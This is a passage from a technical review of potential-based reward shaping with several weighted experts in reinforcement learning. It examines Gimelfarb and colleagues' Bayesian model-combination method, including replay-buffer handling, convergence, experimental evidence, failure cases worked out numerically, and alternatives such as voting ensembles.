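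Bahrpeyma distinguishes three things a designer might want from the buffer: shaping rewards that fit one of the invariance theorems, stored steps that keep the reward the agent actually received, and learning targets that do not keep changing. Each way of handling stored steps gives up at least one of these.

| What the learner does | Fits a theorem | Keeps the original reward | Steady target |
|---|---|---|---|
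| Stores both potentials as they were at the time | Yes, for a changing potential, along the original path | Yes | No |
| Recomputes both potentials with the current weights | Yes, for a fixed potential, until the next change | No | No |
| Changes the weights only at set times and empties the buffer | Approximately, between changes | Approximately | Approximately |
| Limits how fast the weights change | Only if it also stores both potentials, otherwise approximately | Approximately | Approximately |
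| Recomputes only the potential of the state it arrived in | No | No | No |

The first option has a drawback. The potentials cancel along the path that the agent originally took, but a batch of 16 random steps is not a path, and it mixes many versions of the potential. Emptying the buffer removes the mixture but discards experience. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares the options.

The last row shows a mistake to avoid. Suppose the buffer holds steps stored while the bad expert's potentials were in use, and the learner switches to the perfect expert's potential for the state each step enters but keeps the old one for the state it leaves. Moving from A to B then earns 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4, and going back earns 0.9 × 9 + 4 = 12.1. Walking back and forth forever is worth about 78, against 16.6 for going to the goal, so the optimal policy becomes the kind of loop that potential-based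 shaping is meant to make worthless.

Müller and Kudenko, whose potential comes from an AI model's judgements of images, recompute the shaping rewards in the buffer each time they retrain the potential. They cite the 2012 theorem for policy invariance. Bahrpeyma objects that their description leaves unclear whether they recompute both potentials in the shaping reward. He adds that even if they do, the 2012 theorem is the wrong one, because each version of the buffer is a case of the fixed-potential theorem. Müller and Kudenko's pseudocode recomputes "shaping rewards", and their formula for a shaping reward contains both potentials, so they probably update both. If so, the choice of theorem matters less than the fact that the learner faces a series of fixed tasks with the same optimal policies but different Q-values.

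Recomputing both potentials also seems the best fit for Gimelfarb and colleagues' method, whose guarantee already applies to each episode as a task with a fixed potential. It would take little computation and memory because the experts' ratings never change. The learner can store the ratings of the states before and after each step once, then combine them with the current weights whenever it draws a batch. With five experts, that means storing ten numbers per step. The learner would also have to store the task reward separately and mark the steps that end an episode.

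Using up-to-date shaping rewards does not by itself update the network's value estimates. Deep Q-learning usually computes its targets with an older copy of the network, whose values reflect older expert weights, so a target can combine a new shaping reward with an outdated estimate of later rewards. Learners that sum rewards over several steps before using an estimate also have to avoid mixing rewards computed with different weights in that sum. SARSA and tabular Q-learning without a buffer avoid the problem of stored rewards, but, as Bahrpeyma notes, any learner still has to adapt to a changing reward.

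### Do the weights settle?

None of the invariance theorems requires the weights to settle, because they concern which policy is best, not what a learner does. For a tabular agent with a discount factor below 1, settled weights would be enough for the agent to learn the best policy. The standard proof that Q-learning converges still holds when the rewards contain errors, if those errors shrink to zero. So if the combined potential approaches any limit, even the worst expert's potential, the Q-values approach the correct shaped values for that limit, given suitable learning rates and continued exploration.

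Gimelfarb and colleagues leave open whether the weights approach a limit. There is reason to expect that they do, because the weights move less if the total count keeps growing, and the returns become more predictable once the agent has nearly stopped changing its policy. But the weights also shape the rewards, which influence the policy, which determines the returns that set the weights. Duan's convergence proof does not cover such a feedback loop.

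Small changes in the weights can also cause large changes in the potential. If two experts rate a state at 20 and −20, moving 0.01 of the total weight from one to the other changes the combined potential by 0.4. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, that change is 40% of the size of one step's reward.

Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence for one kind of changing potential, the agent's own value estimate multiplied by a constant η. Each round of updates multiplies the distance between any two sets of Q-values by at most |η| + γ|1 + η|. If this factor is below 1, the Q-values and the potential converge together, and the differences between actions' Q-values are the same as in the original task. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.05, the factor is 0.995, compared with 0.9 without shaping, so the guaranteed convergence is much slower.

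This proof does not carry over to a weighted combination of experts. Adamczyk and colleagues can treat the potential and the Q-values as one object because the potential is a fixed function of the Q-values. The experts' weights depend on all past returns, including the effects of random exploration, so two agents with identical Q-values can have different weights.

An agent may be able to learn the optimal policy even if the weights never settle. Before 2012, some researchers believed that an agent could not converge until its potential had converged. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, with a reward of -1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. In one condition, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the random potential ranged from 0 to the state's distance from the goal, which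 tended to draw the agent away from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, both shaped agents took longer to learn than an agent without shaping, but all three learned the 41-step route. The entirely random potential performed worse than the distance-based one, perhaps because moving away from the goal is sometimes correct in a maze.

The maze experiment shows that convergence is possible even when the potential keeps changing, but random potentials are a fairly easy test. In the first condition every state's potential averages 25, so over many visits the advice amounts to noise around a constant. An expert's weight could instead drift in one direction for hundreds of episodes, and the values the agent had already learned would lag behind it throughout.

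The agent also needs enough exploration to correct its old values. In Gimelfarb and colleagues' grid experiments, the probability of a random action started at 1 and shrank by 2% per episode, so after 200 episodes only about one action in 57 was random. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so the expected number of random actions would not exceed 10,000 even if training went on forever, and the condition that the agent keeps trying every action does not hold. If the weights change late in training, a good action could keep a stale low value because the agent never tries it again.

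## What did the experiments show?

Nobody has proved that the weights converge on good experts, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments. Gimelfarb and colleagues reported in 2018 that an agent with five experts soon learned to rely on good advice and performed about as well as an agent given only good advice. Every set of experts included at least one good one, so the experiments do not test whether a mixture can outperform its best member.

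The experiments used two tasks and three learners: tabular Q-learning, tabular SARSA and deep Q-learning. Agents that followed each expert alone served as a comparison. The learned policies were tested during training, and the results were averaged over 100 runs for the tabular learners and 20 for deep Q-learning.

### Collecting flags on a grid

The first task comes from Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper. The agent must collect flags in a fixed order on a five-by-five grid and then reach a goal. It receives a reward of −1 for each valid move and −2 for an invalid one, such as walking into the edge or trying to collect a flag out of order. Future rewards are not discounted, so the optimal value of a state, V*, is minus the number of steps the best policy still needs.

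The five experts supply these potentials:

- V* itself
- a flag-counting rule, −22(5 − c − 0.5)/5, where c is the number of flags collected so far
- zero everywhere, which is the same as no shaping
- random numbers between −20 and 20
- the negative of V*

The flag-counting rule also comes from Ng, Harada and Russell. It treats the task as five equally long stages totaling 22 steps, and the agent as always halfway through its current stage. The potential is −19.8 at the start and rises by 4.4 with each flag. The table gives the agent's reward per move, including the penalty of 1.

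| Expert | Step closer to the next flag | Step away from it | Step that collects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Flag-counting rule | −1 | −1 | 3.4 |
| Zero | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Negative of V* | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The random expert can turn the same step into anything from −41 to 39.

V* and the flag-counting rule sped up learning by similar amounts with the tabular learners, but V* did considerably better with deep Q-learning. Gimelfarb and colleagues do not explain the difference. With both kinds of learner, V* gives feedback on every move and the flag-counting rule only when the agent collects a flag, so that alone does not explain it.

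The agent that combined all five experts gave most of the weight to V* with every learner, and it performed about as well as the agent that used V* alone. The weight graphs cover about the first 100 episodes, while the performance graphs cover about 350 episodes for Q-learning, 400 for SARSA and 125 for deep Q-learning.

This result is better than it may seem because the combined advice could have been poor at first. The paper does not report the starting counts, but if they were equal, V* and its negative would have canceled, leaving one-fifth of the flag-counting rule plus one-fifth of the random numbers. Collecting a flag would have raised the flag-counting part by about 0.9, while the random part would have changed by about 2.7 on average between any two states. The agent would have had to change its weights early to do well.

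The grid experiment shows only that the agent can recognize a perfect expert, and the episode counts don't include the work of producing that expert.

### Balancing a pole

In the second task, CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up, for up to 500 steps. The discount factor is 0.95. The tabular learners divided the cart's position, the pole's angle and the speeds of both into 162 states, while deep Q-learning used the exact values.

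Three of the experts follow the same pattern as on the grid: zero, random numbers between −20 and 20, and the negative of what was meant to be the best expert. That expert was a small pre-trained neural network with two hidden layers of six units each. The fifth expert was a simple rule based on the pole's angle θ in radians:

Φ(s) = 20(1 − |θ|/0.2618).

The rule gives 20 when the pole is upright and 0 when it leans by 15 degrees. It ignores the cart's position and both speeds. But its scale is right, since an agent that balances the pole for a long time has a return of about 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

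The angle rule was the better expert. Gimelfarb and colleagues explain that the network's estimates of V* were biased and noisy, whereas the rule is closely tied to the goal of keeping the pole upright. They add that the network was even less accurate for the tabular learners, which divide the state space coarsely.

Noise is especially harmful in shaping because the agent receives the change in potential, which can be small compared with the potential itself. When the pole leans by 5 degrees, the rule's potential is 13.3. The shaping reward is 0.6 if the next step reduces the lean to 4 degrees and −1.93 if the lean grows to 6 degrees. A network with the same values on average would favor the wrong move if its potential were 1.4 too low at 4 degrees and 1.4 too high at 6 degrees, and these errors are only about a tenth of the potential.

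Gimelfarb and colleagues conclude from the weight curves that their method can use both formulas and trained networks as experts and that it responds to errors and noise in the advice. The comparison used only one small network design, so it is weak evidence about hand-written rules and trained networks in general. To prevent overfitting, they stopped training once the agent had scored 500 in five consecutive episodes, so the curves do not show whether a successful policy would have got worse with more training.

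### What the design left untested

The experiments compared the combined agent only with agents that followed a single expert. They did not include an agent that weighted the experts equally or one that used Bayesian model averaging, the technique that Gimelfarb and colleagues argue against. On the grid, model averaging would probably have performed about as well as model combination, because one expert was exactly right and either technique should end up giving it nearly all the weight. Model combination should have an advantage when several imperfect experts are better together than any one of them, but neither task was set up to test this.

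A conference reviewer of Gimelfarb and colleagues' paper asked what would happen if the set contained no good experts, or nine bad ones and one good one. The reviewer argued that larger tasks would probably involve more experts, so users need to know how performance changes with the mix of good and bad ones. The reviewer also wanted a comparison with another Bayesian method and suggested BOSS, a 2009 algorithm that considers several possible models of the environment and explores in ways that can rule some of them out. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer withdrew some theoretical criticisms but still saw a gap in the experiments, which included no rival methods, few variants and only toy tasks.

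Another reviewer called the experiments "minimal, but perhaps sufficient" and asked for tasks with sparse rewards, where shaping might improve on the best existing results. Neither task in the experiments has sparse rewards in the usual sense, because the agent gains or loses points on every step.

The remaining reviewer found the simulations convincing but noticed "quite a bit of noise" in the performance curves and suggested averaging over more runs. The problem is worst for deep Q-learning, which was averaged over 20 runs instead of 100. For the same variation between runs, that more than doubles the standard error. The reviewer also said the experts seemed to be either good everywhere or bad everywhere, although in practice two experts might each be useful in a different part of the task. The reviewer later agreed with the others that the simulations were meager and looked forward to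 more in the final version. The published paper still has only the grid and CartPole, and Gimelfarb and colleagues leave large-scale and real-world problems to future work.

### The correction to the code

Gimelfarb and colleagues corrected an error in the order of the Monte Carlo returns in a later version of their code. It is unclear from their notes whether the error affected the published curves, though it may have. The new version leaves out notebooks containing outdated experiments.

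If the mistake reversed the returns within each episode, it could have mattered a great deal. Suppose the agent completes the grid in 22 steps, the fewest possible. The correct returns run from −22 at the start to −1 before the last move. V* forecasts them perfectly, while the expert that always forecasts zero has a mean squared error of 172.5. Reversing the returns leaves the zero expert's error unchanged but raises the error of V* from 0 to 161, which is only slightly better than the zero expert's.

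The published weights went mostly to V*, but this does not show that the code was correct. An untrained agent can wander for all 200 steps of an episode, so many of its returns are far below every forecast. Such returns, in any order, shift weight toward the experts with the lowest forecasts, including V*. Running the corrected code on the original tasks would settle the question, and both tasks are small enough that this would take little compute.

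### Replications and later uses

As of late 2026, neither the original researchers nor anyone else appears to have published a replication of the shaping experiments. Researchers have reused one part of the method, the rule for updating the weights.

*ε-BMC* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2020) uses the 2018 update to set the exploration probability ε. The learner's target is a weighted average of two estimates of the return. The greedy estimate is Q-learning's usual target, and the uniform estimate averages over all next actions. The weight on the uniform estimate is ε, so the agent can learn ε by treating the two estimates as experts. Because Q-values change during learning, *ε-BMC* replaces the normal distribution with a Student t-distribution, which tolerates outlying returns better.

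These experiments were more thorough than the 2018 ones. Gimelfarb and colleagues used a similar grid, CartPole and a supply-chain task with random demand, ran each experiment 100 times and showed standard errors on the curves. They compared their method with fixed values of ε, schedules that reduce ε over time and VDBE, an earlier adaptive method. Their method usually matched or beat the best alternative, although VDBE converged slightly sooner on the grid with a tabular learner.

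The results provide little support for the claim that the update distinguishes good experts from bad ones. In this version, the "observed return" is the weighted average of the greedy and uniform estimates. If ε is 0.2 and these estimates are 10 and 5, the average is 9, which is nearer the greedy estimate. The greedy estimate therefore gains weight, which moves the next average closer to it. Gimelfarb and colleagues prove that ε can never rise if it starts at 0.5 or below, and they present this as a convergence guarantee. But under that condition, the data can only affect how fast the greedy estimate gains weight and can never shift weight to the uniform estimate.

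In the 2020 experiments, the method was sensitive to the starting counts. With the tabular learner, Gimelfarb and colleagues used counts of about 1 on the grid, 10 on CartPole and 1,000 on the supply-chain task. The 2018 paper does not report its starting counts, which would make an exact replication harder. *Dealing with uncertainty* adopts the exploration method in a network with memory, but does not use it to combine experts' potentials.

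Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee returned to reward shaping with several advisers in *Contextual Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning Domains via Deep Mixtures-of-Experts* (2020). Each adviser is a policy from a task already solved, paired with a model of how that task behaves. A neural network gives the advisers weights that vary by state, based on how well each model predicts the agent's next state rather than on returns.

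In one experiment, similar to the case the reviewer had raised in 2018, the agent had to cross a 30-by-30 maze with four rooms, and each adviser had an accurate model of only one room. The agent learned the task with state-dependent weights, but shaping based on any single adviser failed to converge within 200,000 steps. State-dependent weights also did better than the rival methods in the maze, in a version of CartPole with slippery and rough patches, and in a spacecraft-landing task where rewards came only at the end. Gimelfarb and colleagues did not compare them with the 2018 method, so they did not measure how much state-dependent weights improve on a single set of weights. By 2021, Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee were using quadratic programming instead to weight several imperfect demonstrators.

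Other researchers have mentioned the shaping method without testing it. Bonyadi, Wang and Ziaei (2020) summarize it in *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* and note that final performance depends on the experts supplied. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) lists the 2018 paper in its references. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review of changing reward functions has a category for shaping methods based on uncertainty but does not cite the 2018 paper. The omission is only weak evidence of neglect, because Bahrpeyma reviewed a selection of papers found by following citations and does not claim to cover the whole field.

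## Which experts does the method come to trust, and when is it wrong?

The method comes to give the most weight to the experts whose potentials are closest to the returns the agent gets during training, but these are not always the experts that speed up learning. An expert guides the agent through the differences between its potentials, which make some moves more attractive than others, whereas its weight depends on the potentials themselves. An expert can therefore predict returns well but guide the agent badly, or the reverse. The examples below are calculations from the method's formulas, not experimental results.

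### Good guidance at the wrong level

Suppose V* is −10 in some state. A "shifted" expert rates every state 30 higher than V*, so it gives this state 20, while a "zero" expert rates every state 0. The agent observes a return of −10, and the standard deviation is 10. The shifted expert misses by 30 and the zero expert by 10, so the return is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely under the zero expert. If both experts start with a count of 1, this return lowers the shifted expert's weight from 0.50 to 0.34.

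The shifted expert is nevertheless far more useful than the zero expert, which gives no guidance. Without discounting, the extra 30 cancels out of every shaping reward except the one for the last step, so until then the agent gets the same guidance as it would from V*.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for a method called HuRL. It gives the agent a guess at V* and lowers the discount factor, so that the agent looks fewer steps ahead and relies on the guess for the rest. They show that adding a constant to the guess doesn't change how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. This doesn't establish their broader conclusion that only the ordering of the states matters, since two guesses can rank the states identically and still differ by more than a constant. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary potential-based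 shaping, which made a standard learner perform worse than no shaping in their simulated robot tasks. They attribute this partly to the change in reward scale.

This problem could easily arise with a published potential. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, the most helpful potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and returns were never negative. An expert that predicted zero in every state would therefore have been at least as close to every possible return. If Gimelfarb and colleagues' method had combined the two, the useless zero expert would have gained weight throughout training.

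An expert's values can also be on the wrong scale. Planning programs often estimate how many steps remain to a goal, and *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) uses such estimates as potentials. With discounting, even a perfect step count differs from V*. For example, with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal has a value of about −63, not −100. The paper therefore converts the step count into a discounted value before using it.

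If the designer doesn't know how an expert's numbers were produced, the agent can estimate each expert's average error and subtract it. Suppose the agent visits two states equally often, with returns of −10 and −4. After correction, the shifted expert forecasts both returns exactly, while the zero expert forecasts −7 in both states and misses each return by 3. With a standard deviation of 3, each return favors the shifted expert by about 1.6 to 1.

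This correction depends on the returns seen so far, which can be far from V* early in training. Using the corrected numbers only to compute the evidence is also safer. If the agent also used them for shaping, it could not apply the correction to terminal states, whose potential must stay at zero.

### Returns from an untrained agent

Returns measure how well the agent currently plays, so early in training they can favor a pessimistic expert over one that supplies the optimal value, V*. Suppose V* is −10 in a state, but an untrained agent gets returns near −100 from it, and the pessimistic expert rates every state −100. With a standard deviation of 50, each early return favors the pessimist by about 5 to 1. But the pessimist's potential is the same in every state, so it gives the agent no guidance about where to go.

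Once the agent plays well and its returns are near −10, the evidence favors V* by the same 5 to 1, but the weights take time to recover. Starting from counts of 1 each, ten returns of −100 give the pessimist a weight of 0.91 and raise the total count from 2 to about 8. The first return of −10 then lowers the pessimist's weight by 0.028, and V* overtakes the pessimist after nine such returns. With the same weights but a total count of 100, the first drop would be only 0.0025, because the steps shrink as the total count grows.

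With exact updates, the two experts have equal weights again when the agent has seen as many good returns as bad ones. For an agent that first saw 100 returns of −100, the table shows the most probable weight of V* under model combination and the probability of V* under model averaging.

| Later returns of −10 | V*, combination | V*, averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
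| 110 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Model combination starts to recover sooner but takes much longer to finish. It favors the mixture that best fits the whole record of returns, and the pessimist still fits the first 100 better. The model does not account for the fact that a worse player produced those returns.

Differences in episode length can slow recovery further. The agent records one return per step, so on the grid one bad episode of 200 steps can contribute about as many returns as nine good episodes of 22 steps each.

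A misleading expert can also keep the agent away from the returns that would show the expert is wrong. Suppose an agent near the start gets returns of 10 because it has not found a valuable room next door. An accurate expert rates the start at 40 and the room at 50, and a misleading expert rates them at 10 and 5. With a standard deviation of 20, each return favors the misleading expert by about 3 to 1. Without discounting, the shaping reward for entering the room is 10 from the accurate expert and -5 from the misleading one. The combined potential discourages entering once the misleading expert has more than two-thirds of the weight, which takes three returns if both experts start with a count of 1.

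Early evidence can also favor a useful expert. If an agent in the corridor moves at random, its expected returns from A, B and C are 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67. An expert that supplied these numbers would forecast early returns well. It would also guide the agent correctly, with a shaping reward of about 0.23 for moving from B to C and −0.23 for moving from B to A.

Cheng and colleagues give a similar example, a row of ten states where the best policy is always to move right. They compare the value functions of a random policy and a short-sighted one. The random policy earns less from the starting state, so its value there is further from V*, but its values rise and fall across the row in the same way as V*. With the discount factor halved, HuRL still found the best policy when it used the random policy's values, but not when it used the short-sighted policy's values.

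In HuRL, a guess of state values can provably work well even if it is too low, provided it is "improvable". A guess is improvable if, in every state, some action's immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state is at least as high as the guess for the current state. Any policy's value function meets this condition, even an untrained agent's. So pessimism alone is not a reason to reject an expert.

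### Forgetting old returns

One remedy for misleading early returns is to give them less weight as they age. Economists do this in a forecasting method called dynamic model averaging, which raises the density of each past observation to a power that shrinks with age. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, the exponent for an observation from 100 steps ago is about 0.37.

*Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (Yusupova, Pavlidis and Pavlidis, 2019) shows that forgetting may not be enough. In its simulation of a series of 300 values, a different one of three models generated each block of 100. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, the first model kept almost all the weight to the end, because the computer had rounded the other two weights to zero by the end of the first block. A factor of 0.9 allowed a slow recovery after the first change, but by the second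 change the third model's weight had also reached zero. Some versions of the method add a small constant to every weight to prevent this, and its size strongly affects how quickly the weights adapt.

Gimelfarb and colleagues' method could be made to discount old evidence by multiplying every count by 0.99 before each update. Since a return adds at most 1 to the total count, the total could then never grow past 100, and the weights could keep changing. A designer would also need to set a minimum count. When all experts have equal evidence, the update itself leaves the counts unchanged, so over a long run of such returns the repeated multiplication would otherwise shrink them towards zero.

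An alternative is to fix the step size directly. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, describe an algorithm called Soft-Bayes that changes each weight by

ηwᵢ(eᵢ/ē − 1).

The Soft-Bayes update is the same as the change in the expected weights in Gimelfarb and colleagues' method, except that a learning rate η replaces 1/(α₀ + 1). With a constant η, the agent would respond to a new return as strongly after a million returns as after ten. Soft-Bayes has guarantees on how well its weights predict compared with the best fixed weights, but not on how well the experts guide exploration.

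With either remedy, the weights keep responding to random variation in the returns and may never settle. The agent then has to keep adjusting its Q-values to a changing potential. The rate of forgetting is also hard to choose. Yusupova and colleagues point out that no single forgetting factor is best for a whole series if the speed of change varies, and an agent's returns often change quickly at first and slowly later.

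### Mixtures and blends

The model assumes that each return comes from one expert's bell curve, but the agent uses the weighted average of the experts' potentials, so the weights that best fit the returns may not give the most accurate average. Suppose two experts rate a state 0 and 10, and every return from it is 3. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give the correct potential of 3. But each return is closer to 0 than to 10, so each update moves weight to the expert who rated the state 0, even after that expert's weight passes 0.7.

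With a standard deviation of 5, the evidence favors that expert by about 2.2 to 1. If both experts start with a count of 1, exact updates give that expert a weight of 0.71 after four returns, which makes the combined potential 2.9. After 100 returns, the weight has risen to 0.98 and the combined potential has fallen to about 0.2.

This happens because the returns vary so little. If they followed a bell curve around 3, with a variance more than 40% of the variance the method assumes, some returns would be close enough to 10 for the other expert to keep some weight. But the method calculates its variance from the returns in all states, so it can be much larger than the variance in any one state. The problem is therefore most likely to occur in predictable tasks where different states have very different values.

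*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where choosing the mixture that best predicts the data gives almost the same squared error as choosing weights to minimize that error directly. The data come from a normal distribution centered at 3.4, and the eight candidate models are normal distributions with the correct variance, centered at 1, 2 and so on up to 8. Bayesian model averaging settles on the model centered at 3.

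In the two-expert example, minimizing the squared error between the combined potential and the returns would solve the problem by choosing weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Yao and colleagues call this "stacking of means". Lecture notes from the University of Toronto explain the difference in terms of training. Comparing the models' average with the target encourages them to cooperate, while training each model on the cases where it already does better encourages them to specialize.

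Stacking of means requires the agent to track more, since it needs to know how the experts' potentials vary together as well as how well each one forecasts. Several sets of weights may fit equally well but may give very different shaping rewards in states the agent has not visited. In Yao and colleagues' example, any weights fit if the weighted average of the models' centers equals the mean of the data. The method also still fits the returns of the current policy, so it does not correct the bias from early training.

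### Experts that know only part of the task

The method also works poorly when experts are useful in different parts of the task, a case that a conference reviewer raised. Suppose a task has two equally common rooms. One expert supplies V* in the first room and −V* in the second, and the other expert does the reverse. Equal weights make the combined potential zero everywhere, so the agent gets no guidance even though one expert is correct in each room.

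The agent may also spend most of its early training in the room where it starts. Suppose 90% of its returns come from that room, and the expert with the better forecast always has evidence of 0.8 against 0.2 for the other. The best single mixture then gives all the weight to the expert on the first room, so the potential has the wrong sign when the agent finally reaches the second room.

Weights that depend on the state would solve this but take more memory. With separate counts for five experts in each of CartPole's 162 states, the agent would store 810 counts instead of five. The lack of data for each state may be a bigger problem than memory. Each state's counts would be updated only with returns from that state, so they would change slowly. States the agent has not visited, which are often where it most needs guidance, would keep their starting weights.

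Grouping similar states would let them share evidence, but someone has to choose the groups. A neural network can instead learn which states are similar. Gimelfarb and colleagues later took this approach with a different kind of evidence, but concede that it makes a general convergence guarantee impossible.

More detailed weights are also harder to estimate. *SpatialDuet* (2026), which describes a system that assigns spatial tasks to two expert programs, reviews evidence of this from economic forecasting. Stock and Watson found in 2004 that estimated weights often do worse than a simple average of the forecasts, and Smith and Wallis attributed this in 2009 to errors in estimating the weights. To address this problem, the system pulls the estimate for each type of task towards that of a larger group. An agent could do the same with its weights in rarely visited states, but it would then react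 more slowly in states that really are unusual.

### Duplicated and outnumbered experts

Copies of an expert receive identical evidence, so they keep equal weights if they start with equal counts. Together they act like one expert with a larger starting count. Adding copies of a bad expert therefore gives its advice more influence at the start of training, when guidance is most valuable.

A good expert may also be heavily outnumbered. Suppose one good expert and nine bad ones, as in another reviewer's question, all start with a count of 1, and each return gives the good expert evidence of 0.8 and every bad expert 0.2. With exact updates, the good expert's expected weight reaches 0.5 after 14 returns and 0.9 after 110. Against a single bad expert, it would reach 0.9 after 12. So the good expert wins in the end if the returns keep favoring it, but a crowd of bad experts delays this considerably.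 (If the bad experts forecast early returns better, they gain weight first and the delay is longer.)

Model averaging has the same weakness. Yao and colleagues kept adding copies of the model centered at 4 to their example, with the sample size fixed at 15. Model averaging gave that model more weight and predicted worse, while stacking was unaffected apart from small numerical differences. They also mention "dilution priors", which give less initial weight to models that resemble each other. In this method, the designer could divide one starting count among all the copies, so nine identical experts would start with a count of 1/9 each.

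Reducing the counts of duplicate experts is simple when they are exact copies, which the designer can find by comparing the potentials before training. For near-copies, the designer must decide how similar two experts have to be to be treated as duplicates. Two experts may also agree because each found the right answer independently, and reducing their counts then discards useful information.

### One variance for every state

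Because the method pools all the returns into one variance, bad early returns keep it high long after the agent has improved. Suppose half the recorded returns are −100 and half are −10, which gives a standard deviation of 45. A new return of −10 then multiplies the odds of an expert that forecast −10 over one that forecast −20 by only 1.025. With a standard deviation of 5, the factor would be about 7.

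Computing the variance from recent returns would correct this, though the estimate would be noisier. Using a separate variance for each state would also help, but the designer would have to set a minimum variance so that the agent did not reject a useful expert over a tiny error.

The Student t-distribution that Gimelfarb and colleagues use in *ε-BMC* would soften the evidence. In the example of the shifted expert, a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 10 reduces the evidence against the expert from about 55:1 to about 11:1. Each return adds one degree of freedom, and after 100 returns the ratio is back to about 47:1. The t-distribution therefore helps most at the beginning and does little about an expert with a permanent offset.

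### When no weighted average matches V*

If V* is outside the range of the experts' ratings in some state, no weights can match it there. Even if V* is within the range in every state, a single set of weights may not match it in all of them. Suppose one expert rates two states 0 and 0, another rates them 10 and 5, and V* is 3 in both states. The second expert would need a weight of 0.3 in the first state and 0.6 in the second.

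Shaping can help the agent even if the combined potential does not match V*. If every expert in the corridor supplied exactly half of V*, the combined potential would also be half of V*. The shaping reward would be 0 for moving from B to C and about −0.1 for moving back, so the advice would still favor the right direction, but at half the strength. The problem is serious when every available weighted average of the experts' potentials ranks important states wrongly. The method would still pick the weights that best fit the returns, and a reader could not tell from the weights alone that all the advice was poor.

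A designer could add a zero expert to the set, which lets the agent weaken bad advice. But if the returns are near zero, the zero expert may also take weight from useful experts, as in the lava example.

A more flexible repair is to fit the weights by regression on the returns, without requiring them to be positive or to sum to one. Policy invariance does not depend on either requirement. The expert that supplies −V* would then be as useful as the one that supplies V*, because the agent could give it a weight of −1. However, a few unrepresentative returns could also give a good expert a negative weight and reverse its advice. Requiring positive weights that sum to one keeps the combined potential from matching V*, but it also prevents this reversal and so limits the damage when the agent misjudges an expert.

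## What other ways are there to use several advisers?

Besides averaging the experts' potentials, a designer can train one learner per expert and have the learners vote, phase out all advice as the agent gains experience, or test which advice earns the most task reward. These methods avoid some of the errors that come from judging experts by their forecasts, but they need more computation or more episodes, or they lose the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

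### One learner per expert

In *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues train a separate learner for each potential. All the learners use the same experience, but each adds a different expert's shaping reward to the task reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues object to adding the potentials together because, where experts disagree about part of the task, their potentials can cancel out.

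The learners choose an action by rank voting. With three actions, each learner gives 2 votes to the action with its highest Q-value, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Suppose three learners have these values for driving left, coasting and driving right.

| Learner | Q-values (left, coast, right) | Votes (left, coast, right) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Second | −500, 100, 900 | 0, 1, 2 |
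| Third | 5, 4, 4.5 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Total | −492, 106, 905.5 | 4, 2, 3 |

Adding up the Q-values would make the agent drive right, only because the second learner's numbers are so large. The vote picks left.

Every learner has the same number of votes, and the method doesn't measure which expert is better. Bad advice still loses its influence, because all the shaped tasks have the same optimal policy and the learners start to vote alike as they approach it. Until then, three badly advised learners can outvote a well-advised one.

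Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, where the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until the car gets out of the valley. One potential rewarded being further to the right, towards the goal. This advice is partly wrong because the car first has to back away. The other potentials rewarded height and speed. The table shows the average return over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes. The last two rows come from a separate set of runs that included the speed potential.

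| Policy | Whole run | First fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −336.3 | −784.7 | −185.1 |
| Position | −310.4 | −378.5 | −290.3 |
| Height | −283.2 | −594.2 | −182.3 |
| Vote of position and height | −211.2 | −330.6 | −180.2 |
| Speed | −158.6 | −182.1 | −150.2 |
| Vote of all three | −168.7 | −214.8 | −161.7 |

Position was the better adviser early on and height was better later. The vote did about as well as whichever was ahead, and over the whole run it clearly beat both. The 2018 experiments on model combination were not set up to find this kind of result. When one adviser was best throughout, as speed was, the vote did slightly worse than that adviser, and the difference was statistically significant at the end of training.

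The designer had tuned the scale of each potential beforehand, which takes many training runs. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015) instead uses an ensemble with several copies of each potential at different scales. On Mountain Car, the researchers multiplied each of the three potentials by 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and added an unshaped learner, which made 16 learners. Their vote did as well as an ensemble with tuned scales, even though the height potential's performance depended heavily on its scale. On a pole-balancing task, a vote of 11 learners eventually matched the vote of the five that used the better of two potentials.

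Unusually, the agent in these experiments acted at random throughout training, and the researchers paused every few episodes to test what the learners had learned. Shaping could not steer the agent towards useful experience, so all the benefit came from spreading information about values faster. This makes the results hard to compare with Gimelfarb and colleagues'. Harutyunyan and colleagues had in mind a robot that follows a safe exploratory routine while it learns something else. Their convergence guarantee also holds only if the agent's behavior stays fixed or changes slowly, so it would not cover an agent that acted on the vote as it learned.

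Sixteen learners need no more experience than one, but they need more computation because each has its own value function. Model combination adds only one count per expert to a single learner. The extra computation matters little with the simple linear learners that Harutyunyan and colleagues used, but much more if each learner is a large neural network.

### Letting the advice fade

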